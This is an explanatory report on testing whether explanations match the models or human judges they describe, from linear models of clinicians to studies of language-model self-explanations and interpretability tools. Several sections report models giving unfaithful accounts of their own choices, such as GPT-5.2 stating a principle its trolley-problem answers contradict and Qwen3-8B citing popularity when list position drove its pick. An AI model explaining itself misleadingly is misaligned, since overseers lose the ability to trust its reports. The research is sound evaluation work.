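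The weights in a formula can also mislead people about which information a judge uses. In an example that Hoffman took from a textbook, a judge's judgements correlate 0.4 with one cue and 0 with another, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression gives the first cue a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of −0.566. Hoffman points out that the second cue would get this weight even if the judge had never seen it.

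These numbers could come from a teacher who rates pupils' ability after talking with them. Suppose the investigator has the pupils' scores on a written test, which depend equally on ability and reading speed, and a separate measure of reading speed. Subtracting reading speed from the test score leaves a better measure of ability, so the formula predicts the teacher's ratings better when it gives reading speed a negative weight. Statisticians call reading speed a suppressor variable here because it removes an irrelevant part of another variable. The negative weight seems to show that the teacher marks down fast readers, although the teacher may not know which pupils read fast.

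Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each weight by the cue's correlation with the judgements, then divide by the share of variance the formula explains. This gives the test score a relative weight of 1 and reading speed a relative weight of 0. The 0 is right for this teacher, but another teacher might see both numbers and deliberately allow for reading speed when interpreting the test. That teacher's ratings could have exactly the same correlations. The remedy would then still give reading speed a weight of 0, because the correlations alone can't show which teacher produced them.

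Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information by importance. Judge 18's points were close to the relative weights from the formula, while Judge 15's differed more, even though the formula predicted Judge 15 better. With only two judges, this may be chance, and a judge's account of the weights may be wrong.

In another case, a psychologist known as D rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D described looking for an overall pattern, in which some scores mattered only in pairs and scores near the average mattered little. Hoffman turned this account into a formula that multiplied the paired scores together and gave extra weight to extreme ones. Its predictions correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

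### Judges whose rules are known

Before accepting that D added up the scores, we would want to know how well a weighted sum predicts a judge who does use patterns. Rorer tested this in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, first presented in 1971, by programming a computer to act as the judge. The computer rated medical school applicants on three scores, each with four levels, using one of eleven known rules. Rorer then analysed its decisions as if a person had made them.

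One rule multiplied two of the scores and added nothing, yet a weighted sum correlated 0.88 with its decisions. The correlation was 0.96 for a rule that added two scores and squared the total. It was lower for some other rules, such as 0.75 for one that rated each applicant by the lowest of the three scores.

Real judges are also inconsistent, so Rorer added random errors until two sets of decisions by the same rule would correlate only 0.60. For the rule that squared the total, a weighted sum fitted to one set of decisions correlated 0.72 with a second set. A more flexible formula that included squares and products reached only 0.74. Someone who saw these figures without knowing the rule would have little reason to reject the weighted sum. D's ratings are therefore weak evidence that D ignored patterns. They are also weak evidence about D's own account, because Hoffman's formula was only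 one way to express that account mathematically.

Some of Rorer's other rules are methods that members of an admissions committee had said they used. The table shows how three of these rules treat the same applicants. Under the rule in the last column, the judge considers the scores in order and stops at the first one that is clearly high or low.

| Applicant | Rate by the weakest score | Count the strong scores | Follow the first clear score |
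|---|---|---|---|
| All three scores excellent | top rating | 3 of 3 | admit |
| All three scores poor | bottom rating | 0 of 3 | reject |
| First poor, other two excellent | bottom rating | 2 of 3 | reject |
| First two excellent, last poor | bottom rating | 2 of 3 | admit |

The rules all lead to the same decisions for applicants with consistent scores. They differ only for applicants with mixed scores, who may be uncommon if good students tend to do well on everything. A committee could then replace one rule with another and rarely change a decision, but an applicant with one poor score would have very different prospects.

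When two judges admit the same applicant, a record of which scores each one looked at could still show that they decide differently. A judge who follows the first clear score can stop reading after one excellent mark, but a judge who looks for the weakest score has to keep reading.

### Formulas that outperform the judge

The formulas can even outperform the judges they describe. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used data from 29 clinical psychologists who rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The clinicians based their ratings on the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of those scores to each clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. The formulas' predictions correlated 0.31 with the diagnoses on average, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians, and 25 of the 29 formulas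 did better than the clinician they were fitted to.

These figures measure task accuracy. The relevant figure for fidelity is the correlation between each formula's predictions and the clinician's own ratings, which averaged about 0.77.

Goldberg attributes the improvement to the formula's consistency. Clinicians get tired, bored or distracted and so rate identical cases differently, while a formula always gives the same answer. But Goldberg's results suggest that the formulas left out more than these lapses, so they may not be accurate accounts of what the clinicians were trying to do. The part of the clinicians' ratings that their formulas missed had a small positive correlation, 0.08 on average, with the part of the diagnoses that the best weighted sum missed. Purely random lapses would tend to give a correlation of zero, so the clinicians were probably using some informative pattern that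 no weighted sum could express.

Goldberg accepted that such formulas predict judgements well, but thought that some researchers were using them, "probably somewhat inappropriately", to explain how clinicians combine information.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives another reason for caution. If a formula succeeds because it has captured the judge's own weights, it should do better than one with arbitrary weights. Dawes reports a comparison between formulas modeled on judges and formulas whose weights were random except that each cue counted in the right direction. Higher grades, for example, always improved an applicant's rating. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

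| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

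Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights overall, and equal weights did better in every task. So a formula's success at these tasks is not evidence that it has the judge's weights. The judges did seem to know which information to look at and in which direction it pointed.

In the last task, the experimenters set the true values by multiplying the ellipses' size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. Adding the three properties with equal weights gave values that correlated 0.97 with the true ones, even though the true rule adds products of the properties.

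Dawes's table is about predicting outcomes, but the same arithmetic applies to matching a judge. Suppose a judge counts $Y$ twice as much as $X$, and an explanation says the reverse. Dawes notes that $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ correlate 0.80 when $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated and vary equally. If $X$ and $Y$ themselves have a correlation of $r$, the correlation between the two formulas is

$$\frac{4+5r}{5+4r}.$$

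This is 0.93 when $r$ is 0.5 and 0.99 when $r$ is 0.9. An explanation can therefore reverse the judge's priorities and still follow the judgements almost perfectly, as long as the two cues usually rise and fall together.

### The dispute over Centaur

Researchers are now having a similar argument about a far more complicated model of human judgement. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters that they trained further on records of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a written account of the experiment that includes the participant's choices so far.

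Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices was about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did well on some experiments that weren't in its training data, including one with three options instead of two. Binz and colleagues present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

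Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that Centaur leads away from such a theory because it proposes no mechanism of thought. They argue that a real theory of cognition rules out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a model like Centaur could learn to predict this if it were in the data. If so, a good fit to human data is weak evidence that the model works as people do. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's responses in economic games much better than those of an artificial agent (64% against 35%). This shows that the trained model is specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection that the same method could have fitted something else.

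*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) adds that the model behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways. According to a news report in Science (2025), critics pointed out that it could recall far more digits and respond faster than people can. If so, Centaur matches people in the recorded experiments but not under other conditions, much as the savings explanation does with the bank's program.

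Another objection, raised in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025), is that Centaur may predict choices without using the information that participants had. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks where Centaur did best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and on two when it was given only the participant's earlier choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

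Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J", and Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four tasks. They took this as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. The result is hard to interpret, because the text still showed a participant pressing other keys. Someone asked to predict the next choice might reasonably conclude that the participant was ignoring the order. Centaur also did best with the original text in every comparison, so it was using more than the participant's earlier choices.

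Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined the question more widely by training smaller models on the same data. They removed different parts of the text in 27 experiments and calculated how much of what eight models had learned survived. With $k$ possible choices, their measure was

$$R=\frac{\ln k-L_{\text{changed}}}{\ln k-L_{\text{original}}},$$

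where $L$ is the average prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) and $\ln k$ is the error from guessing at random. A score of 1 means the change did no harm, and 0 means the model did no better than guessing.

Removing the instructions left a score of 0.84. Oh and Gobet then also replaced the details of what participants saw and were told with vague phrases, so that "a small white triangle" might become "a shape". The score fell to −0.12. With only the earlier choices and a minimal list of options, it was −0.26. On average, earlier choices weren't enough, and the models depended heavily on the information given to participants. In the last two tests the models scored below zero, which is worse than guessing, perhaps partly because the altered text was unlike anything in their training. The tests may therefore exaggerate how much the models normally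 depend on the missing details.

Even if these models use the same information as people, they may process it differently. Oh and Gobet accept this and say that predicting choices doesn't explain the processes behind them. They propose using the models to estimate how predictable people's choices are, so that psychologists can see how much a theory has left to explain.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur in a similar way to improve an explanation of how people choose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. The initial explanation was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. It scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that also penalises complexity, where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers looked at choices that only Centaur had predicted well, and found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable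 expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted combination of the two strategies, which scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur. This fit is good evidence that the formula captures what can be predicted, but it can't show that people combine the ratings in that way.

### Comparing reasons as well as answers

An investigator can look for wrong reasons by explaining the surrogate and the expert with the same method and comparing the explanations. DFKI, in its catalogue of metrics, calls the similarity between them internal fidelity. For example, the investigator might use an attribution method to list the most important features for each model on the same inputs, then calculate how much the lists overlap. They could also compare the changes to an input that would reverse each model's decision.

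A simple attribution method could change one feature at a time and record whether the decision changes. This would show that the bank's program depends only on income and the savings explanation only on savings, so their most important features would never match, despite the 95% agreement. Comparing the changes that would reverse a refusal would also reveal the problem, because a refused applicant would need a higher income under the program but a savings account under the explanation.

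The check is only as reliable as the attribution method. Suppose the method measures how much the approval rate differs between people with and without each feature, and half the applicants meet the income threshold. The program approves everyone who meets it and no one else, but it also approves about 95% of people with savings accounts and 5% of people without them. The method would therefore wrongly rate savings as almost as important to the program as income, and income as almost as important to the savings explanation as savings. A comparison of the two most important features for each would find a perfect match.

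The length of the lists also affects how much they overlap. If there are ten features and each list contains five, two lists drawn at random will share 2.5 features on average, an overlap of 50%. An overlap score therefore needs a baseline, just as an agreement rate does.

Despite its name, internal fidelity needn't reveal anything about internal steps. The two formulas in Hoffman's example give the same output for every pair of positive numbers, so any attribution method that only changes inputs and observes outputs must treat them identically. The check is worth doing when a surrogate has a good score because it can expose a false claim about dependence that a high agreement rate conceals. It could be useful for cases like Burger's, where the feature with the largest weight changed but agreement hardly changed. But if the attribution method misses the same thing in both models, their explanations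 will match for the wrong reason.

### Widening the inputs or choosing the simpler explanation

An investigator who already has both explanations in mind can often fix the problem in the bank example with a better test set, by choosing cases where the two explanations disagree. The savings rule and the exact income rule differ on 5% of applicants, so a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them ($0.95^{20}\approx0.36$). But an investigator who suspects that income is the real reason can invent one well-paid applicant without savings and decide between the two rules with a single query.

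A less targeted approach is to change the inputs slightly and see whether agreement falls. DFKI lists a measure of this kind. A large fall would be a clear warning, but a small one is less reassuring, because the changes may not separate the features that matter. For example, adding a little random noise to the applicants' incomes would barely affect the savings explanation's score. Formal tests based on changing inputs are designed to use more carefully chosen changes.

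The harder problem is that the investigator may not have thought of the right alternative. If the investigator checked an explanation against Craven's small network on 22 of its 32 possible cases and it matched on all 22, $2^{10}$, or 1,024, different rules would still fit those 22 cases. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are more than a million cases, too many to show a doctor.

Unusual inputs can also change how the expert decides. A doctor who receives an impossible combination of test results may suspect a clerical error and abandon the usual method.

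No realistic test can eliminate every alternative, and choosing the simplest explanation that fits can still give the wrong reasons. Preferring simplicity is sensible for prediction, because simpler formulas often work better on new cases. But in Rorer's simulations, the computer that squared its total looked almost exactly like one that simply added, and Rorer notes that a preference for simplicity would have led researchers to the wrong rule. In the bank example, simplicity gives no reason to prefer the true explanation, because asking whether someone has a savings account is at least as simple as comparing an income with a threshold.

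Preferring simpler explanations helps only if there is reason to think the expert is simple in the same way. Someone who knows that the bank wrote its program as a single income threshold can reasonably rule out more complicated explanations. An explanation's agreement with the program's decisions can't show that the bank wrote it this way.

### When the outputs match on every input

A bolder reply is that once an explanation matches the expert on every possible input, nothing remains to explain. This is correct for claims about behaviour. Someone who says "the program approves everyone who earns at least 30,000 and refuses everyone else" has said what it does in every case, and as long as the program stays the same, nothing discovered about its code could make the statement false. A complete match also shows which changes to the input would change the decision, as it did for Craven's small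 network.

An explanation can agree with the expert on every answer and still describe steps the expert doesn't take. For example, suppose two programs decide whether a positive whole number is divisible by nine. One divides the number by nine and checks for a remainder. The other adds up the digits, repeats this until only one digit is left, and checks whether that digit is nine. Both programs give the same answer for every number, but the explanation "it adds up the digits" is true only of the second.

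The difference matters when someone changes the program. Suppose an engineer wants to test for divisibility by seven and replaces nine with seven in both programs. The first program works and accepts 14, but the second adds 1 and 4, gets 5, and wrongly rejects it. An engineer who relied on a false account of the steps would have broken the program with this change, even though the account had predicted every earlier answer correctly.

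The time a program takes to answer and the effects of altering it could also be counted as behaviour. If so, the original comparison left some behaviour out, and the investigator also needs to measure speed, errors and the effects of alterations. Those measurements are a reasonable way to learn about the program's steps, and researchers with access to a model's internals do something similar when they alter its parts. But accepting this means giving up the claim that matching the answers leaves nothing to explain.

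Hoffman disagrees with Orr and colleagues about how much this matters. Hoffman held that a formula that predicts judgements is a sufficient explanation for scientific purposes, even if it resembles nothing inside the judge. Orr and colleagues consider mechanism the foundation of any theory of cognition. Each view suits some questions better than others. A refused loan applicant gains little from learning the order of the program's calculations. A psychologist studying how people remember a list wants to know the steps, and a model that predicts every answer could still fail to identify them.

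## Explanations in words, tested by whether a reader can predict the expert

A reader has to turn an explanation in words into predictions before its agreement with the expert can be measured, so the agreement rate depends partly on the reader. Given the explanation "I went mainly by her age and the type of chest pain", one reader might predict 70% of the expert's answers correctly and another 85%, depending on how well each reasons and what each already knew about heart disease.

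Researchers therefore usually measure how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions. This removes part of the reader's contribution from the score, but much of it remains.

### Measuring how much an explanation helps

The usual protocol has five steps:

1. The investigator gives the expert a case and records its answer and its explanation.
2. The investigator picks a counterfactual input, such as a patient who differs from the first in age and blood pressure.
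3. A reader sees the original case, the expert's answer to it and the counterfactual input, and predicts the expert's answer to the counterfactual input.
4. The reader makes the same prediction with the explanation as well.
5. The expert answers the counterfactual input, and the investigator marks both predictions.

If $A_0$ is the share of correct predictions without explanations and $A_1$ is the share with them, the simulatability gain is $A_1-A_0$. A reader who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

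$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

Suppose a reader predicts 80% of the expert's answers correctly without explanations and 86% with them. The gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the normalized gain is 0.30. For a reader who started at 50%, the same 6 points would give a normalized gain of only 0.12. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse. The score becomes unstable when the baseline is high. For a reader who starts at 95%, one extra correct prediction in 100 adds 0.20.

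Mayne and colleagues call this a measure of faithfulness, but it compares only outputs, so in this report's terms it measures fidelity on changed inputs. Predicting the answer to a changed input is a better test of claims about what the expert's answer depends on than predicting the original answer, although a reader can still make the right prediction for a wrong reason.

### Models that explain their own answers

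Mayne and colleagues applied the protocol to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven datasets. Six contained yes-or-no questions about a described person, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will soon resign. The seventh contained questions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, each pair made up of an original and a counterfactual. In the six datasets about people, both descriptions in a pair came from existing entries and differed in at most two features. Five language-model setups, some of them also among the 18, served as readers.

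On average, explanations from each of the 18 models improved the readers' predictions. The improvement was smallest for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, where the readers' accuracy rose from 65.7% without explanations to 69.5% with them. It was largest for Gemma 3 4B, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. The normalized gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Beyond a modest size, bigger models didn't reliably give better explanations. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a normalized gain of 0.28.

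Normalizing doesn't remove the reader's influence. With Qwen3-32B as the reader, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 0.34. With GPT-5 mini, it rose from 77.9% to 83.2%, a gain of 0.24. But the readers largely agreed on which models gave the most useful explanations, so the scores are better suited to ranking models than to rating any one of them.

A reader might also benefit from any sensible explanation, whether or not it comes from the model that gave the answer. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gains for the top three models in each family. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

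| Model family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 | 92% |

Models' own explanations worked better in every family, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to their own reasons that an outside observer lacks. One of their examples may illustrate this. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon, but GPT-5.2 stressed that she had just joined, while Sonnet stressed that her salary was low for her age and education. When the researchers gave her a longer tenure and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five readers predicted both results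 correctly from the models' own explanations and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

On average, though, about nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap. Models from different companies may weigh the features in similar ways, in which case another model's explanation would be roughly true of the first. But some of the gain may have little to do with the reasons given. Without explanations, the readers expected a change too often. In pairs where the model gave the same answer twice, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the reader, compared with 12% to 20% when they had the explanation. An explanation that lists several grounds for an answer could correct this habit by making the answer look more stable, even if the grounds were wrong.

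Mayne and colleagues also counted the cases in which all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. For the ten models they list, the share ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%. They call these explanations highly misleading, which is a little too strong, because the count can include cases that every reader also got wrong without the explanation.

Their clearest example is a version of the trolley problem. A car with failed brakes would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. That contradicts the stated principle, but both answers fit a preference for sparing women, since the men died each time. The model answered each version only once,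 so it could also have given these answers by choosing at random. However, Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question, and explanations of such dilemmas were the least useful in general. Their average normalized gain was 0.06, compared with 0.43 for the diabetes questions. For Gemma 3 12B it was −0.30, so readers would have predicted that model's moral choices better without its explanations.

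Randomness in the models' answers doesn't account for most of what the readers missed. The researchers asked two models the counterfactual questions many times and calculated how well a reader could do by always predicting the model's most common answer to each question. That reader would have had a normalized gain of 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured gains were 0.36 and 0.35.

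### Explaining behaviour that looks odd

Questions about diabetes and income have a small, known set of features, and an investigator can guess which of them matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, wanted to test explanations of behaviour whose causes nobody knew in advance. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system in which one language model investigates another. It works in four stages:

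1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model reads the answers and flags behaviour that seems unexpected.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers to each version, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

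In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers, treating "max" as an upper limit. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

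Karvonen and colleagues check readers' predictions against the measured results of individual edits rather than against the investigator's explanation, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. A reader sees the conversation and a description of an edit, then estimates the probability that the edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the right answers clear, the researchers used edits that had changed it by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The edits that made little difference are also plausible causes of a change, because the investigator had thought them worth trying.

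They first used this test on three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into features, each with a short label. The reader, Claude Opus 4.8, either saw only the conversation or could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

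None of the tools improved the reader's predictions for either target model. The researchers scored predictions by the chance that the reader gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, access to a tool changed this chance by between −0.012 and +0.004 across the settings they tried. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better as readers.

The tools' reports usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's reports stated a cause and its effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The reader had to guess the connection, and a vivid description could suggest the wrong one. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name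 from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the reader decided that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Given only the conversation, the reader had noticed the default and leaned towards the right answer.

The researchers then asked the target models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behavior, and gave the explanations to five readers of different strengths. The explanations didn't help any of the readers. After that, they trained both models to write explanations like CHIVE's, including predictions about which edits would matter. These explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate.

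This can happen if the explanations are better than a weak reader's guesses but worse than a strong reader's. Suppose anyone who follows them is right 70% of the time. A reader who would otherwise be right 60% of the time gains 10 points, and one who would be right 80% of the time loses 10. Karvonen and colleagues found that the trained models made confident, specific predictions that were often wrong, which could easily persuade a strong reader to abandon a good guess.

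### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, so model quality doesn't explain their different results. Its explanations raised readers' accuracy from 72% to 80% in the study by Mayne and colleagues but gave no benefit in the study by Karvonen and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues ran it without step-by-step reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models don't reason step by step either, and their explanations helped readers in the Mayne study. Reader strength can't be the whole answer either, because even the weak readers in the Karvonen study learned nothing from the untrained models' explanations.

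Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks account for the difference, which seems right, though incomplete. An explanation of a decision about a patient can easily cover most of the features that might change, because there are only about a dozen. A long conversation can change in far more ways, so an explanation may not mention the phrase that the investigator edits.

The choice of behaviour probably matters too. Mayne and colleagues took ordinary questions from standard datasets. A sensible explanation of an ordinary answer is often roughly true, which would also explain why another model's explanation worked nearly as well. CHIVE looks for behaviour that seems strange, where the sensible explanation is more likely to be false. In one investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and its reasoning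 mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it only 4 times in 30. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected the model to keep choosing the show after the move.

If this is the main reason, language models' explanations are least useful for the odd behaviour that people most want explained. The two studies differ in too many ways to confirm that it is. Running CHIVE's experiments on a random sample of unremarkable answers would help test this, since the models' explanations should be useful there if it is right.

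The studies also reached different conclusions about self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did after the same training. This suggests that the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations is fragile. It doesn't contradict their finding, because answering yes or no about an edit is a different task from explaining an answer.

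### People as readers

The readers in both studies were language models, and people may respond differently. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each person saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up with and without an explanation.

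Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of 0.05. With 700 predictions in each condition, that is 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. The explanations raised average confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A user who trusts an explanation because it feels enlightening may likewise have gained confidence but little ability to predict the expert.

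The participants' notes suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up, and badly when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

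Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger model's by about 15, far more than they helped people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the language models could apparently decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on one type of follow-up, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may have come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Using a language model costs less than recruiting people, but these results give little reason to treat it as a substitute for them.

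### Attributions put into words

Investigators can also write an attribution as a sentence and compare it with a model's own explanation using the same test. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, did this for three small language models that answered questions about short passages. They used an attribution method to find the parts of the passage that had most influenced an answer, then put those parts into a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The reader, GPT-5 mini, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the reader's prediction exactly matched the model's answer.

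| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's justification, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The sentence-level attributions, which came from outside the models, were more useful than the models' own justifications. Attributions to single words were useless, and rewording the sentence-level ones in smoother prose removed most of their benefit.

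Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but mainly because it gave the reader information about the passage. When the reader used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the gain averaged 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 when it used those models' own reasoning. As in the study by Mayne and colleagues, about nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' final explanations helped readers more than the reasoning that preceded them. The reasoning averaged 722 words, about five times the length of the explanations, and the researchers suggest that readers had trouble picking out what mattered.

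### Being right about a little or saying something about a lot

In a game with many possible situations, even a true explanation may not cover the case that an investigator chooses. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by deriving the tests from each explanation. The researchers trained three policies for Crafter, an open-world survival game. One policy seeks diamonds, another hoards items and the third avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of a policy's action and writes five predictions based on what the explanation implies. Each prediction gives a change to the situation and the action that should follow. The researchers then make each change, run the policy and count the correct predictions.

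Like the precision of a single rule, this score counts only the situations in which an explanation makes a prediction. It does not measure coverage, the share of situations in which the explanation makes one. Suppose one explanation is only that a policy sleeps when it has no energy left. This is right 90% of the time but applies to 2% of situations. Another explanation makes predictions in 60% of situations and is right 70% of the time. The first has higher precision, but someone watching the game could use it to correctly predict only about 2% of the policy's actions, compared with 42% using the second.

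Kim and colleagues recognise this and ask a language model to rate how informative each explanation is, but the rating doesn't measure coverage well. Explanations written by a language model that had no tools for examining the policy scored 0.85 out of 1 for informativeness, although only 14% of the predictions drawn from them were correct. The rater was probably responding to how much the text seemed to reveal. Testing every explanation on the same set of situations would be a better check, and the researchers suggest adding one.

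Their own method, FAX, improves precision by testing claims before a user sees them. A language model drafts an explanation using attributions and other tools, then splits it into separate claims. To test the claim that a policy made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system might remove the iron from the scene and run the policy again. If the policy still makes the pickaxe, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.

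| Method | Correct predictions | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 14% | 0.85 |
| Draft explanation, no checking | 17% | 0.90 |
| Draft revised after reflection | 18% | 0.84 |
| Draft revised after testing each claim (FAX) | 46% | 0.90 |

Asking the language model to reconsider its draft made almost no difference, while running the policy more than doubled the score. FAX has an advantage because its checks resemble the final test: both change the situation and run the policy. A claim that held after one such change is more likely to hold after another. Even so, more than half of the predictions from FAX's explanations were wrong. An explanation whose claims have all passed a check still needs a warning that they may fail in a slightly different situation.

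### From a decision tree to a sentence

FAX needs to run the policy on edited situations. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model explain a policy using a surrogate, a decision tree. They fit the tree to the policy with DAgger, which has an expert label the states an imitator reaches. When a user asks about an action, they follow the tree from root to leaf for the current state and collect the tests on that path. They translate these tests into text and give them to the language model with a description of the game and a few examples, and the model writes the explanation.

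One of their games is a search-and-rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble so that a medic can reach victims. Suppose the engineer walks east, towards both an unexplored room and a pile of rubble. If the tests along the path check only which rooms the engineer has explored, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring and will ignore the rubble for now. Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that any engineer would clear rubble first. In 20 ambiguous situations where the agent was exploring first, half involving the engineer and half the medic, GPT-4 identified this strategy 90% of the time with the path and never without it. The researchers had programmed the agents' strategies, so they knew the right answer.

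They also asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the new explanations as with none, which would take someone from being right 50% of the time to 80%. The new explanations helped about as much as a human expert's. People did much worse when they saw the path's tests in a plain template, even though it contained the same rules. Rewording helped these readers, but it removed most of the benefit for GPT-5 mini in the study of attributions, so the best wording may depend on the reader.

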